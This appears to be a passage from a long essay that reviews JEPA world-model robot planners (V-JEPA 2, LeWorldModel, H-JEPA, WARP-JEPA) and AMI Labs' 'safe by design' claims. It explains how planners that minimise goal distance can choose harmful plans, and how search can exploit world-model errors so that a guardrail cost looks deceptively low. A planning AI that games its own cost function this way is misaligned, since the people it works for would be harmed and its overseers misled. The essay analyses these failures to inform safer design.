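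The planner also considers only small movements. Assran and colleagues restrict each candidate action to an "L1-Ball of radius 0.075" and give the largest possible movement as about 13 cm. These figures are inconsistent, because a movement whose three components add up to at most 7.5 cm can't cover 13 cm. The program presumably limits each component separately to 7.5 cm, which allows movements of up to 7.5 × √3 ≈ 13 cm.

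This limit is the closest thing in the paper to a guardrail. It applies whatever the goal is, and the planner can't exceed it to do better on the task. However, the stated reason for it is that large actions are "relatively out-of-distribution for the models", so predictions would be unreliable because the training data contain few such actions. The limit is a simple way to keep the planner away from plans whose results the model can't predict reliably, a problem that LeCun's 2023 slides list as unsolved. Short movements may also make the arm a little safer, since it takes a new picture after each one. But the limit ignores what is in the way, so it allows a 10 cm movement into someone's fingers while preventing a 30 cm sweep through empty air.

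The cost offers some accidental protection because it compares the whole predicted scene with the whole goal photograph. If the photograph shows a glass standing upright, knocking the glass over raises the cost. But the cost doesn't measure how bad a change is, so a broken glass may count for no more than a crumpled napkin of the same size. And if someone's hand is in the camera's view but not in the photograph, the cost is lower for movements predicted to push the hand out of view.

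### The tests in two laboratories

Assran and colleagues ran the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the Droid recordings. Each robot used one ordinary low-resolution camera, and the researchers collected no training data in either laboratory.

In the simplest task, the arm had to move its gripper to the position shown in a photograph. In the three examples for which the researchers plot the distance, it got within 4 cm of the target. The other tasks used a cup and a box. The arm had to grasp the object, move it while holding it, or pick it up and put it somewhere else. For this last task, people supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The planner worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final goal for 4, so it did not have to work out that it must pick up the object before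 moving it.

The table gives success rates over 10 trials per task in each laboratory, with different starting positions and object locations. The comparison system, Octo, imitates human demonstrations instead of planning. Its developers trained it on more than a million robot trajectories, and Assran and colleagues trained it further on all of Droid.

| Task | Octo, average | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, average |
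|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp cup | 15% | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Grasp box | 0% | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Move while holding cup | 15% | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Move while holding box | 70% | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Pick and place cup | 15% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Pick and place box | 10% | 80% | 50% | 65% |

A 65% success rate over 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 41% to 85%. The difference between 15% and 80% on placing the cup is too large to be luck, but the difference between 70% and 75% on moving the box could easily be. The arm placed the box in 65% of trials but grasped it in only 25%, which is odd because it can't place a box it hasn't grasped. The intermediate photographs may have helped with placing, or the grasping task may have had a stricter test of success.

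Assran and colleagues also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generation model, which predicts future frames in its own latent space. They adapted Cosmos to Droid and tested it in the second laboratory with the same kind of planner. Cosmos reached the target in 80% of trials. It grasped the box in 20%, as often as V-JEPA 2-AC did there, but never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task.

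Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each action, even with only 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds with 800 candidates on the same graphics card. At these speeds, planning the 18 steps of a pick-and-place task takes 72 minutes with Cosmos and just under 5 with V-JEPA 2-AC.

Sixteen seconds per action is fast compared with Cosmos, but slow for a robot working around people. The planner uses an image taken before its search begins, so the image is 16 seconds old by the time the arm moves. A toddler can cross a kitchen in that time. Even if a guardrail in the planner's cost function worked correctly, it would be evaluating an outdated scene, so the robot would also need a faster check running alongside the planner.

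### Camera position and other limits

The model isn't given the camera's position, so it has to infer from the image which direction corresponds to a given arm movement, often without the robot's base in view. Before the experiments, the researchers manually tried different camera positions until they found one that worked well. Success rates would probably be lower with a randomly placed camera.

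The researchers measured the effect of camera position separately by moving the camera around the table and recording 200 random arm movements at each position. For each pair of successive frames, they used the planner to infer the action that led from one to the other, then compared it with the real action. The error was roughly 1.6 cm on movements of roughly 5 cm. Apart from a constant scale factor, the inferred movements differed from the real ones mainly by a rotation, whose angle depended on the camera's position. The researchers describe a short calibration to correct this but did not use it in the robot tests.

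Camera feedback corrects much of this error when the arm is trying to reach a goal. If a movement goes slightly to the left, the next picture shows it and the next movement corrects it. The error matters more when the arm must avoid contact, because a 5 cm movement planned to pass 1 cm from a person's hand may hit it before the next picture shows the error.

Assran and colleagues name two further limitations. Planning over long periods is hard because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Goals also have to be given as photographs, although a person at home would find it easier to ask for tea in words. No single photograph can express a prohibition such as "never carry this over a child".

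### Harm, collisions and guardrails

The planning cost in V-JEPA 2-AC has one term, the distance to the goal photograph. Neither the planning section nor the description of the experiments describes a penalty for harm, and the results don't count collisions, excessive force or other unsafe actions. The limitations, the conclusion and the appendix on the robot experiments don't mention guardrails. The conclusion proposes three directions for future work: planning over longer periods with hierarchical models, stating goals in words, and building larger models.

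The system has three of the modules in LeCun's 2022 design: perception, a world model and an actor that searches for low-cost actions. It has no intrinsic cost or critic. People do part of the configurator's job by supplying the intermediate photographs.

None of the robot tasks included a constraint, so the tests don't show whether the architecture can keep to one. Leaving constraints out was not negligent. The paper's main claim is that a model can learn from video most of what it needs to control a robot, and moving a cup across a laboratory table is a reasonable test of that. Ordinary laboratory precautions probably protect people better than an experimental cost term would.

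With little extra work, the researchers could have collected some evidence by counting how often the arm hit something it wasn't supposed to touch in the 140 V-JEPA 2-AC trials in the table above. Zero collisions would have put the true collision rate under those conditions below about 2% at 95% confidence. To test a guardrail, they would also have had to put something in the arm's way, such as a glass of water or a dummy hand, and compare runs with and without the extra term.

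The paper contains a plausible starting point for such a term. Its recognition scores come from small classifiers trained on the frozen encoder's output. A designer could similarly train a classifier to detect a hand under the gripper, apply it to the predicted latent states and add its output to the cost. It is an open question whether the classifier would work as well on predicted states as on real ones, and a planner that scores 800 candidates in each round would have many chances to select one that the classifier misjudges.

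### V-JEPA 2.1

In March 2026, four months after LeCun announced that he would leave Meta, the company released V-JEPA 2.1, again with LeCun as a co-author. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley et al., 2026) was meant to fix a weakness of the earlier encoder, which captured what was happening in a scene much better than where things were. When a one-layer network was trained to estimate depth from V-JEPA 2's output, its typical error on indoor scenes was 0.68 metres. Estimates that far off would be of little use to a guardrail that needs the distance between a mug and a child.

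They traced the weakness to the training loss. Because it counted only the hidden blocks, the encoder had no reason to make the numbers for a visible block describe that block, and could use them to store information about the scene as a whole. V-JEPA 2.1 therefore applies the loss to visible blocks too, with a weight of

λ / √d

where d is the distance to the nearest hidden block, so that visible blocks next to a gap count most. This reduced the depth error to 0.47 metres, but accuracy on Something-Something v2 fell from 72.8% to 62.5% in the same small-scale comparison. Applying the loss at several layers inside the encoder recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. With 163 million images and videos, 2 billion parameters and a final phase at higher resolution, the depth error came down to 0.31 metres and accuracy rose to 77.7%.

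These are gains for safety as well as capability, since a robot has to locate an object to avoid it. They also show that an encoder can score well on recognition and still lose details that a guardrail would need.

Another of the new tests is even closer to what a guardrail would have to do. Given video from a head-mounted camera, the model must predict which object the wearer will touch next, where it is, what they will do with it and, to within a quarter of a second, when they will touch it. V-JEPA 2.1 scores 7.71 out of 100 on this demanding measure, compared with 5.67 for the best earlier system. A robot working at a table with people could use such predictions to avoid their hands, but Mur-Labadia and colleagues test the predictions only on recorded video.

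For navigation, the V-JEPA 2.1 paper reports a trajectory error of 5.687 on a set of recorded drives. The error measures how far the planned route departs from the recorded one, so a low error does not rule out a collision. The paper also reports planning that is ten times faster than in earlier work. TechTalks' *Why Meta’s V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026) gives the planning time as 10.6 seconds, down from more than 100.

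The new robot-arm tests use the same task files as the earlier tests and similar planner settings, but the only object is a cup. Both models took three seconds per action on a faster graphics card.

| Model and horizon | Planning time | Reach | Grasp | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, 1 step | 3 s | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, 1 step | 3 s | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, 8 steps | 14 s | 100% | 80% | 80% |

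The abstract describes this as a 20% improvement in grasping. Each task had ten trials, so successful grasps rose from six to eight, which could easily be chance. Half of that gain appeared only when the planner looked further ahead.

The longer planning horizon is more interesting than the extra grasps. V-JEPA 2 did worse when it planned over more steps, but V-JEPA 2.1 seems to do at least as well with eight steps as with one. If that holds up in larger tests, a guardrail could check eight predicted states, enough to detect some hazards before the arm reaches them.

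Mur-Labadia and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2.1 sometimes closes the gripper too early and misses the cup, and sometimes opens it slightly while carrying the cup and drops it. TechTalks attributes these failures to previous models and to poor depth perception, but the researchers observed them in the new model and blame the planning of gripper movements. If the cup held hot tea, dropping it would be the dangerous failure, but the results don't separate the two, and both lower the success rate equally.

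## H-JEPA and the planning papers of 2026

In Meta's robot tests, the planner never looked more than eight movements ahead, but carrying a mug of tea to an armchair takes hundreds of small movements. Several papers from 2026, three co-written by LeCun, describe attempts to extend that range. Planning further ahead matters for guardrails as well as capability, because a planner can't avoid a harm that would occur after its predictions end.

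### LeWorldModel

In March 2026, researchers at Mila in Montreal, New York University, Samsung and Brown University released a small world model called LeWorldModel, or LeWM. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder and a predictor together from recordings of camera images and actions, without rewards or labels. The model has 15 million parameters, a twentieth of the number in V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor, and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. Its encoder reduces each image to 192 numbers.

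To prevent collapse, LeWM does without the slowly updated copy of the encoder that Meta's models use. It relies on a second term in the training loss:

loss = ‖ predicted next state − actual next state ‖² + λ × SIGReg(states)

The double bars mean straight-line distance, and λ is a weight. SIGReg is a penalty that pushes the latent states in each training batch toward a bell-curve distribution in 192 dimensions. Testing for that distribution directly is hard, so the program projects every state onto 1,024 random directions, which gives a single number h for each state in each direction. It checks whether the numbers for each direction follow an ordinary bell curve. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, if they do so in every possible direction, the states have the intended 192-dimensional distribution.

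The check compares two functions of a variable t:

φ(t) = the average of e^(ith) over all the projected numbers h

φ₀(t) = e^(−t²/2), which is what a bell curve would give

If the encoder has collapsed, every h is the same and φ(t) has size 1 at every t, while the bell curve's value at t = 2 is 0.14. This gap produces a large penalty, so a constant encoder no longer minimises the loss.

The closest earlier model to LeWM, PLDM (2025), also came from LeCun's group and learned its encoder from pixels, but its loss had seven terms with six weights to tune. Trying five values for each weight in every combination would take 15,625 training runs. LeWM has only λ to tune, and any value between 0.01 and 0.2 gave a success rate above 80% on the main test.

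LeWM plans the same way as V-JEPA 2-AC and minimizes the squared straight-line distance between the final predicted state and the goal state. The planner draws 300 candidate action sequences per round, keeps the best 30 and repeats this up to 30 times. Each sequence covers 25 time steps of the simulator. The agent carries out all 25 before it takes a new picture, so if a child moved into its way after the first step, it would not see the child until it had finished the plan.

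The main test is Push-T, in which a dot has to push a T-shaped block into a given position. LeWM succeeded in 96% of trials, PLDM in 78%, and DINO-WM, which plans on top of a large pretrained image encoder, in 92%. LeWM planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It did slightly worse than DINO-WM at moving a cube with a simulated robot arm, and worse than both other models in a simple two-room maze. The comparison with PLDM may slightly favor LeWM, because Maes and colleagues tuned PLDM's weights on Push-T and used the same weights in every environment, while PLDM's developers had tuned them separately for each one.

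Maes and colleagues also trained small networks to estimate physical quantities from the latent state. In the cube environment, the correlation between the cube's estimated and true positions was 0.999. For its rotation about the vertical axis the correlation was 0.16, and the rival models did little better. A guardrail would therefore have good information about the cube's position but almost none about this rotation. The networks estimated the T-shaped block's angle well, with a correlation of 0.99, so the problem doesn't affect all rotations. A designer who wanted to penalise tilting a mug would have to check whether the encoder had kept the tilt.

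Maes and colleagues name short planning horizons as a limitation and suggest hierarchical models as the remedy.

### How H-JEPA stacks its levels

*H-JEPA* appeared in October 2026. Wancong Zhang, Basile Terver, Michael Rabbat, LeCun and Randall Balestriero wrote it. All five list Advanced Machine Intelligence (LeCun's company AMI Labs) as an affiliation, and some also list New York University, INRIA Paris or Brown University. *Hamiltonian JEPA* (Zoabi, Ali and Wolf, 2026) describes an unrelated model from Tel Aviv University with the same short name. That model uses equations from the physics of energy to describe how actions change the latent state. The paper reports 91.9% success on a cube task, but this is not comparable with the cube results below, which come from a different model and test.

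H-JEPA is a stack of LeWMs. Level 1 is an ordinary LeWM, and each of its steps covers 5 time steps of the simulator. Level 2 encodes level 1's latent states into its own latent space and predicts in strides of 10 time steps. Levels 3 and 4 each do the same with the level below, in strides of 20 and 40 time steps. Each level has its own encoder, predictor, prediction loss and SIGReg penalty, and all the levels train together.

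The upper levels also need their own kind of action, because planning a walk across a house one joint movement at a time is impractical. A small network condenses the two lower-level actions in each upper-level step into a "macro-action" of four numbers. These numbers have no fixed meaning and encode whatever helps the upper level predict where the agent will end up.

Suppose a three-level model has to steer the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot, through a maze. At the start of an episode, the model plans as follows.

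1. The encoders turn the current picture and the goal picture into a latent state at each level.
2. Level 3 searches for five macro-actions that bring its final predicted state close to the goal. This covers 100 time steps.
3. Level 2 takes the first state that level 3 predicted, 20 time steps ahead, as its subgoal and searches for two macro-actions that lead there.
4. Level 1 takes level 2's first predicted state, 10 time steps ahead, as its subgoal and searches for the actual joint movements.
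5. The ant carries out those 10 time steps of movement, and the planner starts again from a new picture.

A three-level planner has fewer numbers to choose at once. The ant has eight joints to control at every time step, so a single-level planner looking 115 time steps ahead, as LeWM does in this maze, has to choose 920 numbers at once. In the three-level plan, level 3 chooses 20 numbers, level 2 chooses 8 and level 1 chooses 80.

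### The planning costs

The top level chooses its macro-actions to minimise

‖ ẑ − g ‖²

where ẑ is the state it predicts after the last macro-action and g is the encoded goal picture. This is LeWM's cost again, in a more abstract latent space.

Every lower level receives a list of subgoals s₁, s₂, …, s_K from the level above. It predicts its own states for the same moments and uses the upper level's encoder to translate them into the upper level's latent space, which gives z̃₁, z̃₂, …, z̃_K. It then minimises

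‖ z̃_K − s_K ‖² + β × ( ‖ z̃₁ − s₁ ‖² + … + ‖ z̃_(K−1) − s_(K−1) ‖² )

The first term is the distance to the last subgoal, and β sets how much the earlier ones count. When the agent replans as it goes, as in the maze, K is 1 and only the first term is left.

These two formulas contain only distances to goals and subgoals. An appendix describes one additional term, used in two of the environments with a weight of 0.2, which keeps level 1's movements close to the macro-action chosen at level 2 and is unrelated to harm.

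A guardrail would be fairly easy to add to these formulas. The sum over intermediate subgoals already scores states along the way, so a designer could add a penalty for each predicted state at each level, as LeCun's 2023 slides propose. Every level would need the penalty because level 3's predictions are 20 time steps apart, and a plan could avoid the child in every predicted state but pass over her between two of them. A level 1 planner without a guardrail would take the best-scoring route to the subgoal, even if level 3 had used a guardrail to choose that subgoal.

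### Results in four simulated environments

The researchers tested H-JEPA in two navigation environments, Visual AntMaze and FourRoom, and two manipulation environments, Push-T and the cube. In Visual AntMaze, an ant walks through a maze. In FourRoom, a dot has to find its way between rooms whose doors may be shut. The table gives success rates on 50 tasks per environment, averaged over three training runs.

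| Environment | LeWM (1 level) | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual AntMaze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| FourRoom | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Push-T | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

LeWM's 40% on Push-T and the 96% that Maes and colleagues reported come from different tests. Maes and colleagues set goals at most 25 time steps away, while the H-JEPA researchers set them 75 away. The H-JEPA researchers also replaced LeWM's random search with gradient descent, which lowered the score by about 12 points in Maes and colleagues' own comparison. Most of the drop presumably comes from the greater distance, and it shows how quickly single-level planning deteriorates as goals get farther away.

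The rise from 18% to 73% in the ant maze is far too large to be luck, and the three-level planner also used less computation than the single-level one. To find the source of the gain, the researchers compared H-JEPA with HWM, a hierarchical world model that many of the same people, including LeCun, had published in April 2026. HWM also predicts at several time scales but keeps all levels in a single latent space. They rebuilt HWM with H-JEPA's code, data and training settings. The rebuilt HWM beat LeWM in all four environments, so splitting a long task into short ones helps by itself. Three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as HWM in the ant maze and moderately more often with the cube, while the two were about equal in FourRoom and Push-T.

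Part of the explanation is that straight-line distance is a poor guide in a maze, where an expert on the correct route sometimes has to move away from the goal to get around a wall. Costs were scored on how steadily they fell along such expert routes, with 1 meaning that the cost fell at every step. LeWM-style costs for the final goal scored between 0.48 and 0.75, while costs for reaching the next subgoal scored between 0.89 and 1.00.

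This is progress towards something guardrails need, since a planner that can find a detour around a wall could in principle find one around a child. But the ant can't walk through the wall, so the world model predicts that the ant will get stuck, and avoiding the wall is part of reaching the goal. Nothing physical stops a robot from carrying tea over a child's head, so only an extra term in the cost function could rule that out.

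Push-T is the exception, where two levels help slightly, three do much worse than one, and four almost never succeed. The researchers think the likely cause is too little training data. Each training clip must fit within one recorded episode, and clips must be at least 61 time steps long for a three-level model and 121 for a four-level model. Push-T episodes last 125 time steps on average, so the three-level model gets only 58% as many clips as LeWM, and the four-level model gets 14%.

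The number of clips can't fully explain these results, though. The four-level cube model got only 42% as many clips as LeWM, and fewer in total than the three-level Push-T model, yet it beat LeWM by 23 points. Another result suggests that the problem is in the upper levels. The three-level Push-T model succeeded in 31% of tasks when planning used only its bottom level, but in 17% when the upper levels supplied subgoals. So the subgoals made planning worse, and the lower level has no way to reject a bad one.

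In the ant maze, success also depended on which data each level trained on. The data consisted of recordings of an ant wandering in random directions and of an ant walking purposefully along short routes. A two-level model succeeded in 67% of tasks when level 1 learned from the wandering and level 2 from the purposeful walks, but in only 2% with the datasets swapped.

### The test on real robot recordings

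H-JEPA has not yet controlled a physical robot. The closest the researchers came was an offline test on the Droid recordings. They chose 16 clips in which a person steers the arm to pick something up and put it down. For each clip the planner received the first picture and the last, and produced a complete plan for the roughly seven seconds between them. No arm moved, and the planner couldn't correct itself along the way. The researchers then compared the planned path of the robot's hand with the path that the human operator had taken:

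fidelity = 1 − (distance between planned and human path) / (distance between no movement and human path)

The distance here is the Fréchet distance, roughly the largest gap between two paths when one follows both from start to finish. If the human's path reached 40 cm from its starting point at its farthest, and the largest gap between the plan and that path was 10 cm, the fidelity would be 75%. An arm that stays still scores 0%, and a plan worse than that scores below zero.

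The two-level H-JEPA scored higher than both LeWM and HWM and used less computation than LeWM. In a version trained one level at a time, results on the 16 clips ranged from 0% to 75%, so some plans were no better than doing nothing and others followed the human closely.

The researchers checked the score in the cube simulator, where they could see whether the arm picked up the cube. No attempt below a certain fidelity succeeded, but most attempts above it failed too. They therefore treat a higher score as evidence that one planner is better, without saying by how much. The score is an even weaker measure of safety, because a path can stay within a few centimetres of the human's and still hit the glass that the human steered around, and a different path might be just as safe as the human's and score badly. The researchers name a test on a physical robot as the next step.

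### What the encoder leaves out

H-JEPA's upper levels lose some detail, which the paper presents as a strength. In the ant maze, level 1 keeps both the ant's position and the pose of its legs. At higher levels, the position remains but the leg pose fades, because it can't be predicted 40 time steps ahead and isn't needed to plan a route.

In FourRoom, the agent is a red dot, and a blue dot called the distractor moves independently and occasionally jumps to a random place. The higher levels keep the red dot and lose the blue one, because the blue dot is hard to predict far ahead. That does no harm here, since the two dots can't collide and the blue one has no effect on the task. But the higher levels would lose the blue dot for the same reason even if touching it were disastrous.

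A toddler in a kitchen also moves by herself and is hard to predict. If the top level no longer represents her, a guardrail at that level cannot respond to her. Level 1 may still represent her, but its horizon is only 10 time steps while the upper levels are active. This forgetting was strong in environments where some parts of the scene changed several times faster than others, and weak in Push-T, the cube and the Droid recordings. The problem would therefore be worst for a robot that moves through rooms with people in them, and milder for an arm at a table.

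The failure on the Droid recordings was more serious. Trained in the usual way, the encoder learned to recognise the scene and ignored the robot arm. An appendix of *H-JEPA* proves that SIGReg can't rule this out. Suppose the recordings come from 10,000 different kitchens and the encoder gives each kitchen its own point in latent space, whatever happens in it. Together the points can form a perfect bell curve, which minimises the SIGReg penalty. The latent state never changes within a recording, so the prediction "no change" is always right and the prediction loss is also at its minimum. Yet the latent state contains no information about what the arm is doing. The same argument applies to any penalty that depends only on the overall distribution of the states, not their order in time.

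To fix this, the researchers add an inverse-dynamics term to the loss, an old remedy that PLDM's loss also includes. A small network takes two successive latent states and predicts which action led from one to the other. If the encoder ignores the arm, the network can't do this, so the loss stays high. Planning on Droid worked with this term, but performance was zero without it.

The term forces the encoder to keep what the robot controls but does not require it to keep what other agents, such as people, control. The appendix sorts the contents of a scene into background, things the robot controls, and "distractors", such as other agents and shadows. The proof shows that encoding anything unpredictable raises the prediction loss, so training favors leaving it out.

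A 2022 experiment by Sobal, LeCun and colleagues, discussed in the appendix, shows how selective such encoders can be. The scene contained three dots: one stationary, one moved by actions and one moving at random. A JEPA kept the position of the stationary dot (an error of 0.066, where chance is 0.235) and lost the other two. A model trained to infer actions kept the dot that the actions moved (0.035) and lost the stationary one (0.272). If the stationary dot were a child sitting on the floor, a guardrail built on the second encoder would have no usable information about the child's position.

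A guardrail may still be possible. The extra outputs that LeCun suggested in 2022 could make the encoder keep track of people, but the designer would have to know in advance what the encoder should track. Neither LeWM nor H-JEPA has such an output.

Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes two preprints that LeCun's research circle posted in late May 2026. One contains a formal proof about what a JEPA can learn, and the other presents a benchmark on which current world models are brittle. According to Tech Times, the architecture's guarantees depend heavily on how it is trained. That agrees with the Droid result, but a news summary is weak evidence here, since the proof's value depends on its assumptions and "brittle" could mean many things.

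### Constraints, safety and violations

H-JEPA does not define a safety constraint in its main text or appendices, and none of its experiments counts collisions or other unwanted events. The word "safe" occurs only in the title of a 2023 work on safe hierarchical planning for autonomous systems. H-JEPA cites that work as an example of classical engineering methods, in which people supply the world model by hand.

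The acknowledgements thank a colleague for setting up simulated kitchen tasks "such as ObstacleReach". Judging by its name, this task probably requires the robot to reach for something with an obstacle in the way. It would have been the closest thing to a test of whether the robot keeps to constraints. The paper reports results for a drawer-closing task from the same simulator but none for ObstacleReach.

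Whatever the goal, the upper levels may only choose macro-actions whose numbers fall between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of those seen in training. Like the limit on arm movements in Meta's tests, this limit keeps the planner where its predictions are reliable but doesn't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones.

When Maes and colleagues write about violations, they mean violations of physics. They showed LeWM recordings in which an object suddenly changed colour or jumped to another place, and measured how far the model's prediction was from what came next. The jumps produced a sharp rise in this "surprise" in all three environments tested, while the colour changes produced a weaker and statistically insignificant rise. Engineers could turn the measurement into a useful alarm that stops the robot when the world stops behaving as predicted. But the alarm would go off only after the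 event, so it couldn't help a planner choose between two routes, and it wouldn't go off if the robot did something harmful that the model had predicted correctly.

### Faster planning and misleadingly low costs

H-JEPA's planner is slow. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who did not help build it, measured average episode times as high as 92.5 seconds on a powerful graphics card. On the longer tasks, the search for actions took about 97% of the episode time. Their follow-up, *WARP-JEPA*, keeps the world models unchanged and replaces the search.

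The replacement is small networks trained to generate plans. At the top level, a network generates 32 candidate plans at once. The world model predicts where each would lead, and the planner picks the one that ends closest to the goal. The lower levels do the same with 16 candidates each. Across 30 H-JEPA models, this made episodes 9.6 to 18.8 times faster on the long tasks and about 3 times faster on the cube. Success rates rose by as much as 33 percentage points.

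It may seem odd that a quick guess should beat a thorough search. On Push-T, the researchers compared how good each planner's chosen plans looked to the world model with how well they worked:

| Planner on Push-T | Predicted final cost | Success | Distance from demonstrated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 16.9 | 42% | 4.23 |
| Learned proposals | 73.7 | 48% | 1.25 |

The world model predicted that the plans from the thorough search would end far closer to the goal, but in the simulator they succeeded no more often, and perhaps slightly less. The researchers suggest that the search finds unusual actions that the model wrongly predicts will work. The last column fits this explanation, since the search strayed much further from the training data. This doesn't prove the explanation, because Push-T is also the environment where H-JEPA works worst.

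Part of Byrnes's objection to LeCun's 2022 design rests on the same mechanism, but here it seems to operate when the objective is just the distance to a goal, in a two-dimensional world with a dot and a block. The planner would minimize a guardrail term through the same search in the same world model, so a low predicted guardrail cost could be just as misleading as a low predicted distance. The error would be harder to notice because it wouldn't lower the success rate.

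WARP-JEPA addresses this by training the proposal networks both to reach the goal in the world model and to stay close to what people or scripted controllers did in the recordings. As a side effect, this could make a robot somewhat safer, because a robot that imitates careful operators will pick up some of their care, though it would learn nothing about toddlers from recordings made in rooms without them.

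Adding a guardrail to such a planner would also mean including it in both the final comparison and the training of the proposal networks. Those networks learn to propose plans that score well on distance alone, so all 32 candidates might send the robot straight over the child. If the guardrail were only in the final comparison, the planner would then have to choose the least bad candidate or stop the robot, because it couldn't choose a detour that the networks hadn't proposed.

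## AMI Labs: what the company promises and what it discloses

*H-JEPA* lists AMI Labs as an affiliation for all five authors. LeCun founded the company to continue his research programme, and it has adopted his safety promise. *H-JEPA* contains no guardrail, but a company can also describe its safety work on its website, in talks and in job advertisements.

### Founding, funding and leadership

LeCun spent 12 years at Meta, the first five as director of its research laboratory, FAIR, and the rest as chief AI scientist. Dina reports that he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving. According to *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025), Meta was then turning towards more powerful language models under a new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. In December, LeCun said that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" by generative AI and that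 research like his had to happen elsewhere, so he chose Paris for AMI Labs' headquarters.

LeCun had already used the company's full name, Advanced Machine Intelligence, for his research programme at FAIR and New York University. Meta did not plan to invest, but the two companies planned a partnership.

In March 2026, AMI announced that it had raised $1.03 billion (about €890 million). Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) puts the valuation of the company, then less than three months old, at $3.5 billion before the new money. The investment raised that to about $4.5 billion and gave the new investors roughly 23%. In December, LeCun had been looking for €500 million at a similar valuation.

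The investment firms Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions co-led the round. AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) lists Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, among the other backers. Some of these backers belong to manufacturers that could become customers.

LeCun is executive chairman. The chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who founded the French health-technology company Nabla. Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026) lists four other leaders:

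- Saining Xie, chief science officer
- Pascale Fung, chief research and innovation officer
- Michael Rabbat, vice president of world models and a co-author of *H-JEPA*
- Laurent Solly, chief operating officer

AMI's website also names Min Lin as a founder. None of the listed job titles mentions safety, but in a young company that is weak evidence that nobody is responsible for it, since Xie or Fung could be.

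### The safety claims

On its home page, AMI Labs says it wants its AI systems to understand the real world, have persistent memory, reason and plan, and be "controllable and safe".

Smith quotes the sentence LeCun used to describe the company's goal when he announced it in November 2025. It covers the first three aims but omits the fourth. The omission has little significance, because he had promised systems that were "controllable and safe by design" in his Paris talk nine months earlier.

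According to the home page, action-conditioned world models will let AMI's systems predict the consequences of their actions and plan how to accomplish a task, "subject to safety guardrails". LeCun has used this language in his talks since 2023. AMI wants to develop applications where reliability, controllability and safety "really matter", and names industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare.

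The launch announcement is vaguer than the home page, promising that AMI's systems will plan "under real-world constraints, with an emphasis on safety and reliability". A real-world constraint could be a limit on the pressure in a tank, but it could also be a delivery deadline or the fact that a robot's arm can't pass through a table. The home page doesn't explain what the guardrails are, though, or who will write them, or what a system should do when no plan satisfies them.

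The answers would differ greatly between the uses AMI names. Process control is probably the easiest case. A chemical plant already has gauges for temperature and pressure, its engineers know which values are dangerous, and industrial controllers have planned within hard limits for decades. A guardrail could be as short as

predicted pressure < 8 bar, at every step of the plan

and the main difficulty would be to recover the pressure accurately from the latent state. Smart glasses have no such gauge. They could do harm by telling the wearer to cross a road at the wrong moment, and a guardrail would have to recognise bad advice in situations that nobody listed beforehand. In a hospital, the harm might be a missing allergy in a patient's notes. A company could solve the first of these problems and still have nothing useful for the other two.

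When AMI launched, LeCun said its technology would be "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than large language models, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. He also said that AMI had prototypes with "some level of common sense" that flag a video as impossible if a thrown ball turns into a cube or disappears. This is a sign of progress, as LeCun said, but it is limited as evidence of safety in the same way as the "surprise" test in LeWorldModel, because a machine can predict physical events accurately and still act in ways that harm people.

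His criticism of the competition is stronger. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he complained that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and called acting without such predictions "a very bad way to produce an action". He repeated the argument in Seoul six months later.

### "The only thing they can do"

LeCun made his boldest statement about control before AMI existed. He told *Newsweek* that systems built on JEPA would be controllable because people set their goals and, "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". *Yann LeCun on JEPA* (2025), a blog post, reproduced the passage in April 2025, when LeCun was still at Meta. He was describing research he hoped would work within three to five years. VentureBeat repeated the statement in an article about AMI's funding and the different kinds of world model, so it now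 circulates as a description of what the company is building.

The statement asserts goal-following. To see why constraint-keeping doesn't follow from it, write G for the set of all plans that achieve the goal and S for the set of all plans that respect the constraints. If the planner works perfectly, LeCun's statement means that the chosen plan a satisfies

a ∈ G

while constraint-keeping requires

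a ∈ S

A plan that achieves the goal is guaranteed to be safe only if there is no harmful way to achieve that goal.

Few goals are like that. Suppose a plant manager asks an AMI controller to raise a reactor's output by 10% before evening. One plan runs the reactor hotter than its vessel can safely withstand, and another uses a better catalyst. Both plans are in G. A controller that picks the first still meets LeCun's promise, because it accomplishes the goal it was given and does nothing else.

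With a hard guardrail, the controller can choose only plans that are in both sets. On some days there won't be any, perhaps because the catalyst has run out. It must then leave the output where it is and report to the manager that it can't do what he asked. So a machine with working guardrails must be able to fail at its goals, and the closer LeCun's sentence comes to being true of a machine, the less its guardrails can restrict its plans.

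More charitably, he may count the guardrails among the goals, which would make the sentence consistent with the rest of his design. Even then, "by construction" guarantees only that the planner minimizes whatever cost functions it has, and the protection comes from guardrail terms that someone still has to write.

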